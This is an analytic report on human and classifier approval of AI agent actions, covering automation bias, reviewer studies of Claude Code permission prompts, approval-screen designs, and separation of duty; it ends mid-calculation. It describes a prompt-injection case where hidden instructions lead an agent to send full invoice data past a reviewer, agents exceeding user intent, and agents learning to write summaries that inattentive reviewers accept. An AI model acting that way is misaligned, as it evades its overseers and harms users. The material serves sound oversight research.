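If the reviewer were a conventional program, engineers could get the third input from its code. For a person, they have to measure the catch rate and the false refusal rate by observing decisions on payments whose status they know. Formal methods can still help them choose what to observe. Bolton and colleagues suggest using verification to search a system for conditions in which people might make dangerous mistakes, and then testing people under those conditions.

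### What proofs about the gate secure

Good judgment has no effect unless the software presents the payment to the clerk and obeys the answer. Let *r* be the share of bad payments that reach the clerk, *c* the clerk's catch rate on those payments, and *e* the share of the resulting refusals that take effect. The pipeline then stops a share

*r* × *c* × *e*

of all bad payments. If 90% reach the clerk, the clerk catches 70% of those, and 95% of the refusals take effect, the pipeline stops about 60%. A proof of coverage raises *r* to 100%, and a proof that no payment follows a refusal does the same for *e*. The pipeline would then stop 70%. Any further improvement has to come from the clerk, and if the clerk approves everything, the result is zero.

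Proofs can also cover what appears on the screen. In another study that Bolton and colleagues review, researchers checked whether an infusion pump always displays one of three messages while it delivers medicine. They found that pressing a function key could replace the message while the medicine was still flowing. An engineer could use the same method to check that a warning about changed bank details stays visible for as long as the clerk can press "Approve". Song adds that an interface must not present a result as more certain than the system behind it does. For example, if the system reports insufficient evidence, the screen shouldn't show a green "Confirmed" card.

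A model can also include time, so an engineer can prove that an unanswered request never turns into an approval, or that "Approve" stays inactive for the first thirty seconds.

The left column of the table lists conditions that an engineer can prove, provided the trusted base works correctly. The right column lists related facts about the clerk, which a process model can include only as assumptions.

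| Provable condition | Fact about the clerk that remains open |
|---|---|
| Every payment waits for an answer from the clerk's account | The clerk is paying attention when answering |
| The clerk can refuse every request | The clerk is willing to refuse when a payment looks wrong |
| No payment goes out after a refusal | The clerk refuses bad payments more often than good ones |
| The invoice and the purchase order are on the screen | The clerk reads and understands them |
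| The clerk has at least thirty seconds | The clerk spends the time examining the request |
| Every decision comes with a written reason | The reason is the one on which the clerk acted |
| The software sends exactly the payment that the clerk approved | The clerk would have noticed a wrong amount or account number |

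## Rubber-stamping and automation bias in the review of agent actions

Several research groups have measured how often people reviewing the work of AI systems refuse bad actions, and the results vary widely. Reviewers stopped about 14% of dangerous actions in one experiment and 76% in another that gave them a better screen.

### Not looking and deferring

Suppose the agent proposes to pay the $4,200 furniture invoice to an account that doesn't match the one on file. One clerk presses "Approve" without reading the request, which is rubber-stamping. Another clerk reads it and notices that the account numbers differ, but approves it anyway because he assumes the agent has found a newer number. This is automation bias, because the clerk gave too little weight to evidence against the agent's proposal.

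Both clerks leave the same record. One way to tell them apart is to test them with the opposite software error, such as a mistaken fraud warning on a good payment. The clerk with automation bias will tend to refuse that payment, while the clerk who never reads anything will approve it like all the others.

The difference between rubber-stamping and automation bias matters because a clearer screen can help only a clerk who looks at it. In practice the two failures overlap, since someone who trusts the agent has less reason to look. Neither term applies when a clerk misses a bad payment because nothing on the screen reveals the fault.

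### Anthropic's test of 1,053 reviewers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a model called a classifier replaces the user at most permission prompts, sorting proposed actions into acceptable and dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the classifier with human reviewers.

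Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. As a seeded test, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each session, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 (89%), including all but six of those the testers blocked. The testers blocked about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change with session length.

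With reviewers like these, even a pipeline with a proven approval gate would stop only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and about 5% of those late in a session.

With more than a thousand testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. It is less clear how far the result applies to other reviewers. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. A developer with a live database might read more carefully. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether every tester had a 13.6% chance of noticing one, or whether one in seven would notice nearly all of them and the rest none.

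Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands or whether the position of the dangerous command was random. If the position wasn't random, the fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly may get through more of them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain a change to its product.

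The testers may have rubber-stamped the command, or they may have read it and trusted the agent. The study can't distinguish between the two because it didn't measure whether they read the command. But the decline over a session fits fading attention better than steady trust in the agent.

The classifier's 89% also does not apply to every kind of dangerous action. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history. A user who reviews the action carefully has an advantage over the classifier because they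 know what they meant. Both posts recommend that people still review high-stakes changes.

The classifier also did better in data from real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and habits.

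### A simulated day with 18 requests

Reviewers did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them.

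The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven bad requests (the catch rate) and 5.9% of the necessary ones (the false refusal rate). They had only 18 decisions to make, the descriptions were in plain language, and more than a third of the requests were bad. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, met one bad request in a long series of ordinary ones.

The two experiments also defined a bad action differently. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as bad, including a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of these participants, 88% approved that call, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was traveling. Some of the "misses" may therefore have been reasonable decisions to accept unrequested help.

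Participants who saw fewer prompts approved a larger share of out-of-scope actions. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. These participants saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions shown to them, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Since their own rules determined which prompts they saw, the comparison doesn't establish why their approval rate was higher.

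### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. The company infers that many users click reflexively, but adds that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

With *b* again for the share of bad requests, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false refusal rate, the share of requests that a reviewer refuses is

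*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*.

A 97% approval rate means only that this sum equals 0.03, and many combinations of the three numbers add up to that. Each reviewer in the table receives 10,000 requests and refuses 300.

| Reviewer | Bad requests received | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 300 | 9 | 291 | 291 |
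| Catches bad requests at the testers' rate | 100 | 14 | 286 | 86 |
| Refuses only good requests | 100 | 0 | 300 | 100 |

A reviewer who makes no mistakes and one who refuses requests at random can have the same approval rate and receive the same number of bad requests. Someone has to find out which requests were bad to tell the two reviewers apart.

If the company knows how common bad requests are, the approval rate puts an upper limit on the share of them the reviewer could have caught. A reviewer with a 97% approval rate rejects 3% of requests, so the catch rate is at most 0.03/*b*, where *b* is the share of requests that are bad. If 10% of requests were bad, the reviewer could have caught no more than 30% of them. If only 1% were bad, the catch rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

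Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. This makes it less likely that users defer to the machine in general, because they reject plans much more often than individual commands. But the rejection rate for plans also depends on how many deserved to be rejected. Perhaps 39% of them were unsuitable, or users preferred a different approach. Users have more reasons to reject a plan, which can be wrong in many harmless ways, than a command to list the files in a folder.

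The ways users avoid the prompts are better evidence of inattention. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. These users had decided in advance not to review certain actions. That may be sensible for a narrow rule, such as one that permits a code formatter, but many of the rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

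In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people adjust their scrutiny to the risk of an action, their trust in the agent and the time they have. Repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so the researchers advise against treating them as a stable preference.

### Developers who review code but not actions

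Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how closely they reviewed agents' requests to take seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one of these types without close review.

Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading the finished code can't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

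Developers who knew about the risks didn't report approving actions more carefully either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. People who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents. The survey relied on developers' descriptions of their own habits and doesn't show how many bad actions they missed.

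Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used records of actual reviews to follow 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents for public software projects, over about seven months in 2025. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of a person's reviews, the average approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell during the first half of the year, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

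Yu and colleagues think habituation, a loss of attention through repetition, explains this best, because approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date. But they did not measure the code's quality, so *b* may have fallen while *c* stayed the same. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, because even a reviewer who reads every line writes less when there is less to correct.

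### Four approval screens

Sometimes even an attentive reviewer can't judge a request from what the screen shows. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer has to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

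The researchers compared four screens. The simplest gave a short description of the proposed action, and the next added its exact details. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete log of the agent's steps in order of time. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them according to four principles:

- Quote the user's original restriction word for word.
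- Show the exact action that will run, taken from a trusted record and not from the agent's own description.
- State in one place what the action and the earlier steps will do together.
- Link each claim to the events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

In the example, the reviewer reads on the ledger's screen that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction to send totals only.

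Eighty volunteers took part, 20 for each screen. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, which gave 960 decisions in total.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Acceptable requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 s |
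| Instructions and log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 s |

The catch rate rose from 45.0% with the simplest screen to 75.8% with the ledger. Most of the gain came from additional information. The simplest screen left out the user's restriction and the file's history, so participants who approved unsafe requests on it were not necessarily careless.

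The benefit of arranging the facts is much less certain. Participants with the ledger approved ten fewer unsafe requests in total than those with the log, but each group had only 20 people, who each judged six unsafe requests. Two people who approved everything would account for 12 unsafe approvals, so the result depends heavily on who was in which group. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability under their statistical model, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

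The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to convey such a chain.

Better screens also led people to refuse acceptable requests more often, which matters when bad requests are rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests were bad and reviewers kept the rates they had with the ledger, they would stop about eight bad requests and refuse about 140 good ones. They might not keep those rates, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to stay suspicious. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, but their experiment didn't test this.

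The ledger's statement about consequences can also be wrong. In a separate test on 120 violations, the software that produces these statements missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six more. The participants saw only correct statements. A reviewer who relied on an incorrect statement would show automation bias toward the tool meant to help with the review.

### Experiments on automation bias

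Much of the research on automation bias began in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

Eighty students each followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight sessions, 100 events required them to press a button, for example when a gauge entered its red zone. For half of the students, a computer gave alerts and recommendations. The researchers told these students that the computer could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. The computer gave no alert for six events, and for six others it made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted.

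On the six events without an alert, students who had never had the computer's help missed 3%, while those used to its help missed 41%. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times, and only one student never did.

Students with the computer's help still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. The gain came from events where the computer was right, and its help made students less accurate when it was wrong. An approval gate exists to catch the agent's mistakes, and a reviewer can judge most requests correctly while still missing those mistakes.

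The students underestimated the computer, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Knowing that it made mistakes was therefore not enough to make them check its advice. Experienced pilots behaved similarly in a related study. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they later said that the message alone would not be sufficient evidence of a fire.

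It is unclear how many of the students looked at the instruments before following bad advice. Steering took most of their attention, so some may never have checked. Skitka therefore ran further studies that showed people the computer's advice and the other evidence equally clearly, to find out whether they overlooked the evidence or discounted it.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to check a language model's answers to 48 difficult questions each, on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers knew that the model was usually but not always right. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online and recorded their screens. Afterwards they were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, slightly below the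 model's 75%.

The paper's title refers to the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. Someone who has just read a fluent answer may search for facts that support it. But most participants were not experts, and someone without medical training may not find a mistake about surgery in 20 minutes of research. The experiment shows that effort doesn't guarantee that people will catch mistakes reliably, but it doesn't separate the effect of bias from that of a lack of knowledge.

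Both error rates can be calculated from an earlier study in the same paper, in which 192 people answered four questions each and could question the model before deciding. The model's initial answer was wrong on exactly one question per person. Participants answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly, a catch rate of 37.5%, though in 20 of the 72 cases the model itself had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Overall accuracy was 71%, so participants also got about 103 of the other 576 questions wrong, even though the model's initial answer was right. That is a false refusal rate of about 18%.

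The catch rate was higher than the false refusal rate, so an answer was more likely to be correct if the participants agreed with it. But they corrected 72 wrong answers and changed about 103 correct answers to wrong ones, so they would have scored higher by accepting all of the model's answers. This comparison counts less against review by a payment clerk, because refusing a good payment usually causes a delay that someone can put right, while approving a forgery may lose the money.

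Other experiments have found much lower rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they gave up a correct judgment because of wrong advice. They also corrected 29 mistakes because of good advice. Time pressure didn't make them give up correct judgments more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

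*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public on an identification task. Participants switched from their own answer to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups more often rejected correct advice.

These low percentages don't directly measure how often reviewers catch errors. The 7% in the pathology study is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI's advice was right. In both experiments, people also formed their own judgment before they saw the machine's. At an approval gate, the agent has already drafted the payment when the clerk first sees the case, so the clerk has no earlier opinion to stick to.

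The effort of disagreeing also contributes to rubber-stamping. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, or when they had a favorable view of AI. At most approval gates, agreeing takes one click, while refusing may require an explanation and delay the work.

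Automation bias also depends on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. Experts doing realistic tasks showed weaker bias or none. Anthropic's paid testers had professional experience but no stake in the outcome, so a company's own developers might do better than 13.6%.

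### Whether reviewing erodes the reviewer's skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that months of supervising agents make people worse at supervising them. The discussion so far has treated the reviewer's abilities as fixed, apart from tiredness within a session.

A good reviewer needs the skills of the job under review. A clerk who once processed invoices by hand has learned what a suspicious one looks like. When an agent takes over the processing, the clerk gets less practice, and new clerks may never acquire the skill. Routine approvals also give the clerk few occasions to weigh evidence. As the agent improves, its mistakes become rarer and harder to spot, so catching them takes more skill while the clerk's skill is fading. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

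Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval could make the agent worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired reviewers accept, whether or not the proposed actions are good.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that authorizing an agent's actions in the middle of a long plan is different from evaluating search results, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. Their concern is reasonable, but the paper reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from studies of critical thinking among people who use AI, early brain measurements of people writing essays with it, and developers' accounts of losing touch with their code. None of these measure whether a clerk catches fewer errors after a year of approving agents'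 actions.

The tests described above don't measure loss of skill either. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, which is far too fast for loss of skill to be the cause. The rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues observed took months, but it could reflect habit or justified trust as well as fading skill.

Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users supervise differently, but not necessarily less. According to Blockchain News, new users of Claude Code let all actions run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rises to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In Anthropic's summary, reposted in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, these users stop reviewing each action and step in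 when needed.

On this reading, people learn from experience when to pay attention. Someone who has watched the agent for hundreds of sessions may recognize a mistake early and ignore harmless commands. If Mitchell and colleagues were right that people generally become passive, one might expect fewer interruptions, not more.

But the increase has other possible explanations. Users who have turned off the prompts can no longer refuse an action there, so they have to interrupt the agent instead. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions probably found the agent useful from the beginning, and they may always have worked this way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a more skeptical view of the same data, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more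 often. Although the rate nearly doubles, the increase is only four percentage points.

More importantly, users may interrupt only to add a forgotten detail or change the agent's approach. The data don't show how many harmful actions users stopped, or how many they would have stopped if prompted. To decide between the two views, researchers would have to give the same people comparable seeded tests when they start and again after several months, then compare their catch rates with those of people who kept doing the work themselves.

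In Baum and Laux's terms, a user who approves every command is a gate, and one who watches and interrupts is a switch. When users turn off the prompts, actions no longer wait for a person, so a proof that every sensitive action passes through a human step doesn't apply to those sessions.

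## Separation of duty and the independence of two approvers

When one reviewer misses too many bad payments, an obvious remedy is to add another. Suppose the company now requires two people to approve the $4,200 furniture invoice. Engineers can prove that two different people signed, but the second signature helps less if both people tend to miss the same things. If each misses 1% of bad payments, the pair would miss 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent and 1 in 100 if they always miss the same ones, and the proof would be the same in both cases.

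### Two keys for one lock

Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle separation of privilege in their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs only one. They explain, in a passage that Shostack quotes in full in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, that different people, programs or organizations can hold the two keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information.

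Requiring a second approver makes an attack harder if the attacker has to steal both approvers' keys. But if both approvers look at the same invoice, a forger can deceive them both with one convincing letterhead.

Clark and Wilson's 1987 integrity model applied separation of duty to business software. According to *Commercial Security*, they argued that most companies care more about keeping their records correct than about keeping them secret. In their model, users can change important data only through approved procedures. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and someone must certify that the list keeps incompatible duties apart. For example, Ana might be allowed to confirm deliveries and Ben to approve payments, with neither allowed to do both.

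A fixed division of roles is stricter than many offices need. Ana and Ben could take turns, as long as nobody does both jobs for the same payment. This is dynamic separation of duty, because who may approve a payment depends on who has already worked on it. Nash and Poland give a commercial example of such a policy. They also describe a widely used product for financial transactions that includes a sensible form of separation of duty but doesn't satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules.

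Software for AI agents has begun to adopt the same rule. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that controls which documents agents may use. In its governed mode, nobody can publish a version they wrote, whatever their rank. The system enforces this when it changes a document's status, rather than in the user interface, so a faulty or malicious client program can't get around it.

### Who may do which step

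Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012), in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, define these rules formally. A workflow has a set of steps *S* and a set of users *U*, and a relation *A* lists which user may perform which step. A plan is a function π: *S* → *U* that assigns one user to each step. It is valid if (*s*, π(*s*)) ∈ *A* for every step *s* and it also satisfies any further constraints. Separation of duty between two steps *s* and *s*′ is the constraint

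π(*s*) ≠ π(*s*′).

In their example of a purchase order, one employee signs the note that confirms delivery and a different one countersigns it.

Rules about more than two steps are easier to get wrong. Suppose Ana entered the supplier's bank details, Ben corrected them, and the company wants a third person to approve the payment. Crampton and colleagues define a constraint (≠, *S*′, *S*″), which requires only that some step in *S*′ and some step in *S*″ have different users. If *S*′ contains entering and correcting the details and *S*″ contains the approval, Ana can still approve the payment, because she is not Ben. To exclude them both, the company needs one constraint for entering the details and another for correcting them.

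### A staff list that cannot complete a payment

Strict rules can also leave nobody who is allowed to finish the job. This happens if the accounts pipeline has three human steps, each of which must be done by a different person, and the company employs only two people to do them.

| Step | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Confirm delivery | Ana |
| First approval | Ana, Ben |
| Second approval | Ben |

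The company has two rules. Whoever confirmed the delivery can't give the first approval, and the two approvals must come from different people. Each step has someone authorized to do it, and the staff could follow either rule alone, but not both. Ana can't give the first approval because she confirmed the delivery, and Ben can't because only he can give the second.

The workflow satisfiability problem is to decide whether a valid plan exists, and here none does. Unless the company checks this in advance, it might find out only halfway through a payment. Ana confirms the delivery, Ben gives the first approval, and the payment then waits for a second approval that nobody is allowed to give. The pipeline's workflow net can still be sound in van der Aalst's sense, because soundness doesn't depend on who performs each step.

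*A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) describes the administrator's choice at this point between cancelling the payment and giving somebody an extra permission. If Ana is also allowed to give the second approval, she can confirm the delivery, Ben can give the first approval, and she can give the second. Both rules hold, but one person has done two of the three steps.

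The company could instead hire Carla to give second approvals. The only valid plan is then for Ana, Ben and Carla to do the steps in that order, so payments stop whenever Carla is on holiday. Workflow resiliency is the related problem of checking whether a workflow can still finish when some people are absent. Ben could also sign in with Carla's password while she is away. The records would then show two approvers, although only one person had approved the payment.

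With three steps, anyone can look for a valid plan by hand, but the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2013) credits Wang and Li with showing that the problem is NP-hard even when separation of duty is the only kind of constraint. Their proof uses graph coloring, in which neighboring points must have different colors, with steps as the points and employees as the colors.

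Real workflows usually have few steps, so the problem is manageable. With 20 employees and three steps, there are at most 20³ = 8,000 plans to try, and better algorithms can handle much larger staffs. But Crampton and colleagues' definition doesn't allow loops, so it can't represent the retry branch directly.

### Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act contains a rule of this form for remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The organization using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

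Suppose a stadium lawfully uses cameras that match a visitor to a list of banned fans. The requirement is then that, on every trace, two confirmations of this match come before any action based on it, and

π(first confirmation) ≠ π(second confirmation).

This is a safety property, so an engineer can prove that it holds for a model of the stadium's system. The requirements of competence, training and authority limit who belongs in the relation *A*.

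The article's scope is narrow. It doesn't cover agents that pay invoices or screen job applicants, or systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. For law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the requirement for two people does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

"Separately" could mean that two people each press a button, or that each reaches a conclusion without relying on the other. One of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory and not binding, suggests that automatic logs of the separate verifications may be enough. Such a log would not show whether the second person looked at the face.

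### Two identities and two judgments

Suppose Carla's screen shows the furniture invoice with the note "Approved by Ben, 9:14". She may read the invoice as carefully as if nobody had checked it, or she may assume that Ben checked it and press "Approve" at once. The constraint π(first approval) ≠ π(second approval) holds in both cases. Every safety property proved for the model would still hold if Carla approved everything Ben had approved, just as it would with the button that always approves.

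Separation of duty also doesn't distinguish careful approvers from careless ones. Dos Santos and Ranise call a constraint user-independent if every plan that satisfies it still does so however the users are swapped. Separation of duty is user-independent, so if two careful people satisfy it, two people who never read what they approve would satisfy it in their place.

A proof of noninterference can rule out one kind of influence by showing that Carla's screen is the same whatever Ben answers. For this to hold, the software would have to send every payment to both of them and hide each answer until both have decided. If it hid Ben's signature but sent Carla only the payments he had approved, she would know his answer as soon as a request arrived.

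Even then, they could make the same mistakes. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) distinguishes direct dependence, in which the outcome of one task affects another, from dependence on a common cause, such as stress or a shared expectation. Hiding the answers removes Carla's direct dependence on Ben, but both may have the same training, trust the same agent and see the same misleading summary. To find out how often they miss the same bad payments, the company has to compare their decisions on payments it knows are bad.

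### How much a second approval adds

Let *N* be the share of bad payments that each approver misses. If their misses are independent, both miss a share *N*². In general, both miss

*N* × P(Carla misses | Ben misses).

Swain and Guttmann show how much the second factor can matter. A technician has to open two neighboring valves after maintenance, and the system works if either one is open. The chance of forgetting each valve is 1 in 100, so multiplying the two chances gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But if a technician who forgets one valve always forgets the other, the rate is 1 in 100.

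Their handbook divides the range between these extremes into five levels. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five formulas into one by using a degree of dependence *a* between 0 and 1:

P(Carla misses | Ben misses) = *a* + (1 − *a*)*N*.

The table applies the formulas to two excellent approvers, who each miss 1% of bad payments, and to two approvers like the careful clerk described earlier, who missed 30%.

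| Dependence | *a* | Chance that Carla misses what Ben missed | Both miss, *N* = 0.01 | Both miss, *N* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *N* | 1 in 10,000 | 9.0% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | about 1 in 1,680 | 10.1% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | about 1 in 660 | 12.0% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *N*)/2 | about 1 in 198 | 19.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 30.0% |

Dependence matters most when the approvers are good. Under high dependence, Carla can at most halve the share of missed payments, however small *N* is. Even low dependence limits the improvement to a factor of 20, while independence would give a factor of 100 at *N* = 0.01.

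Adding a second approver also blocks more good payments. The careful clerk refused about 4% of them, so two such clerks would block about 8% if their false refusals were independent.

Complete dependence doesn't require the approvers to communicate. Suppose 1 in 100 bad invoices is a perfect forgery, and Ben and Carla each catch all the others. Each misses 1%, and together they also miss 1%, even if they work in different cities and never learn each other's answers. More generally, let *n* be the chance of missing a particular bad payment. If *n* varies from payment to payment but is the same for both approvers, and they decide independently on each payment, the share that both miss is

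*N*² + Var(*n*),

where *N* is the average of *n* and Var(*n*) is its variance. The more the payments differ in difficulty, the less the second approver adds.

Two approvers' misses can also overlap less than they would if they were independent. Suppose half of the bad payments go to a wrong account and the other half are for furniture that never arrived. Ben checks only account numbers and Carla checks only deliveries, and neither makes mistakes. Each misses half of the bad payments, so if their misses were independent, a quarter would get past both. But together they catch every bad payment. Swain and Guttmann left this negative dependence out of their model because they considered it rare in nuclear plants. Herberger and Boring criticize the handbook's method for not covering the range of possible dependence consistently. A company can create negative dependence deliberately by giving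 its approvers different things to check.

### Evidence for the dependence levels

Swain and Guttmann chose the values of *a*, rather than measuring them, because the results seemed realistic. They had rejected an earlier set of roughly 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 because it made even low dependence too strong. Yang and Park write that the values had no documented technical basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades although the handbook itself recommended revising them.

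Swain and Guttmann advise assuming a higher level of dependence when tasks are close together in time and space, and when people have similar training, status and responsibilities. Two clerks who approve the same payment on the same screen within ten minutes fit this description. For people who check the same routine work one after another, Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence and give no credit for more than two checkers. Later checkers don't expect to find anything wrong and may regard the task as make-work. In one example, an inspector at an assembly plant asked the worker he was checking what the correct setting was, instead of looking it up.

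The handbook also cites an experiment in an electronics plant, where a first inspection found 45% of the defects and a second found about 15% more. An independent second inspection with the same catch rate would have found 45% of the remaining 55%, or about 25% more. This puts *a* in the formula at about 0.39, between moderate and high dependence. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected later checkers in ordinary work to do worse.

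Yang and Park estimated *a* from students' errors on a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. Six of the eight estimates rest on a single trial in which both actions failed, and one person performed both actions in each pair. The results show how to measure dependence, but not how strong it is between two approvers.

### A person paired with an AI classifier

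The second checker can also be a model. Anthropic's comparison of 1,053 testers with the classifier in Claude Code gives enough information to calculate how much the testers' misses overlapped with the classifier's.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either could stop a command, the pair would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. With independent misses, the expected rate would have been

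1 − (116/1,053) × (910/1,053) = 90.5%,

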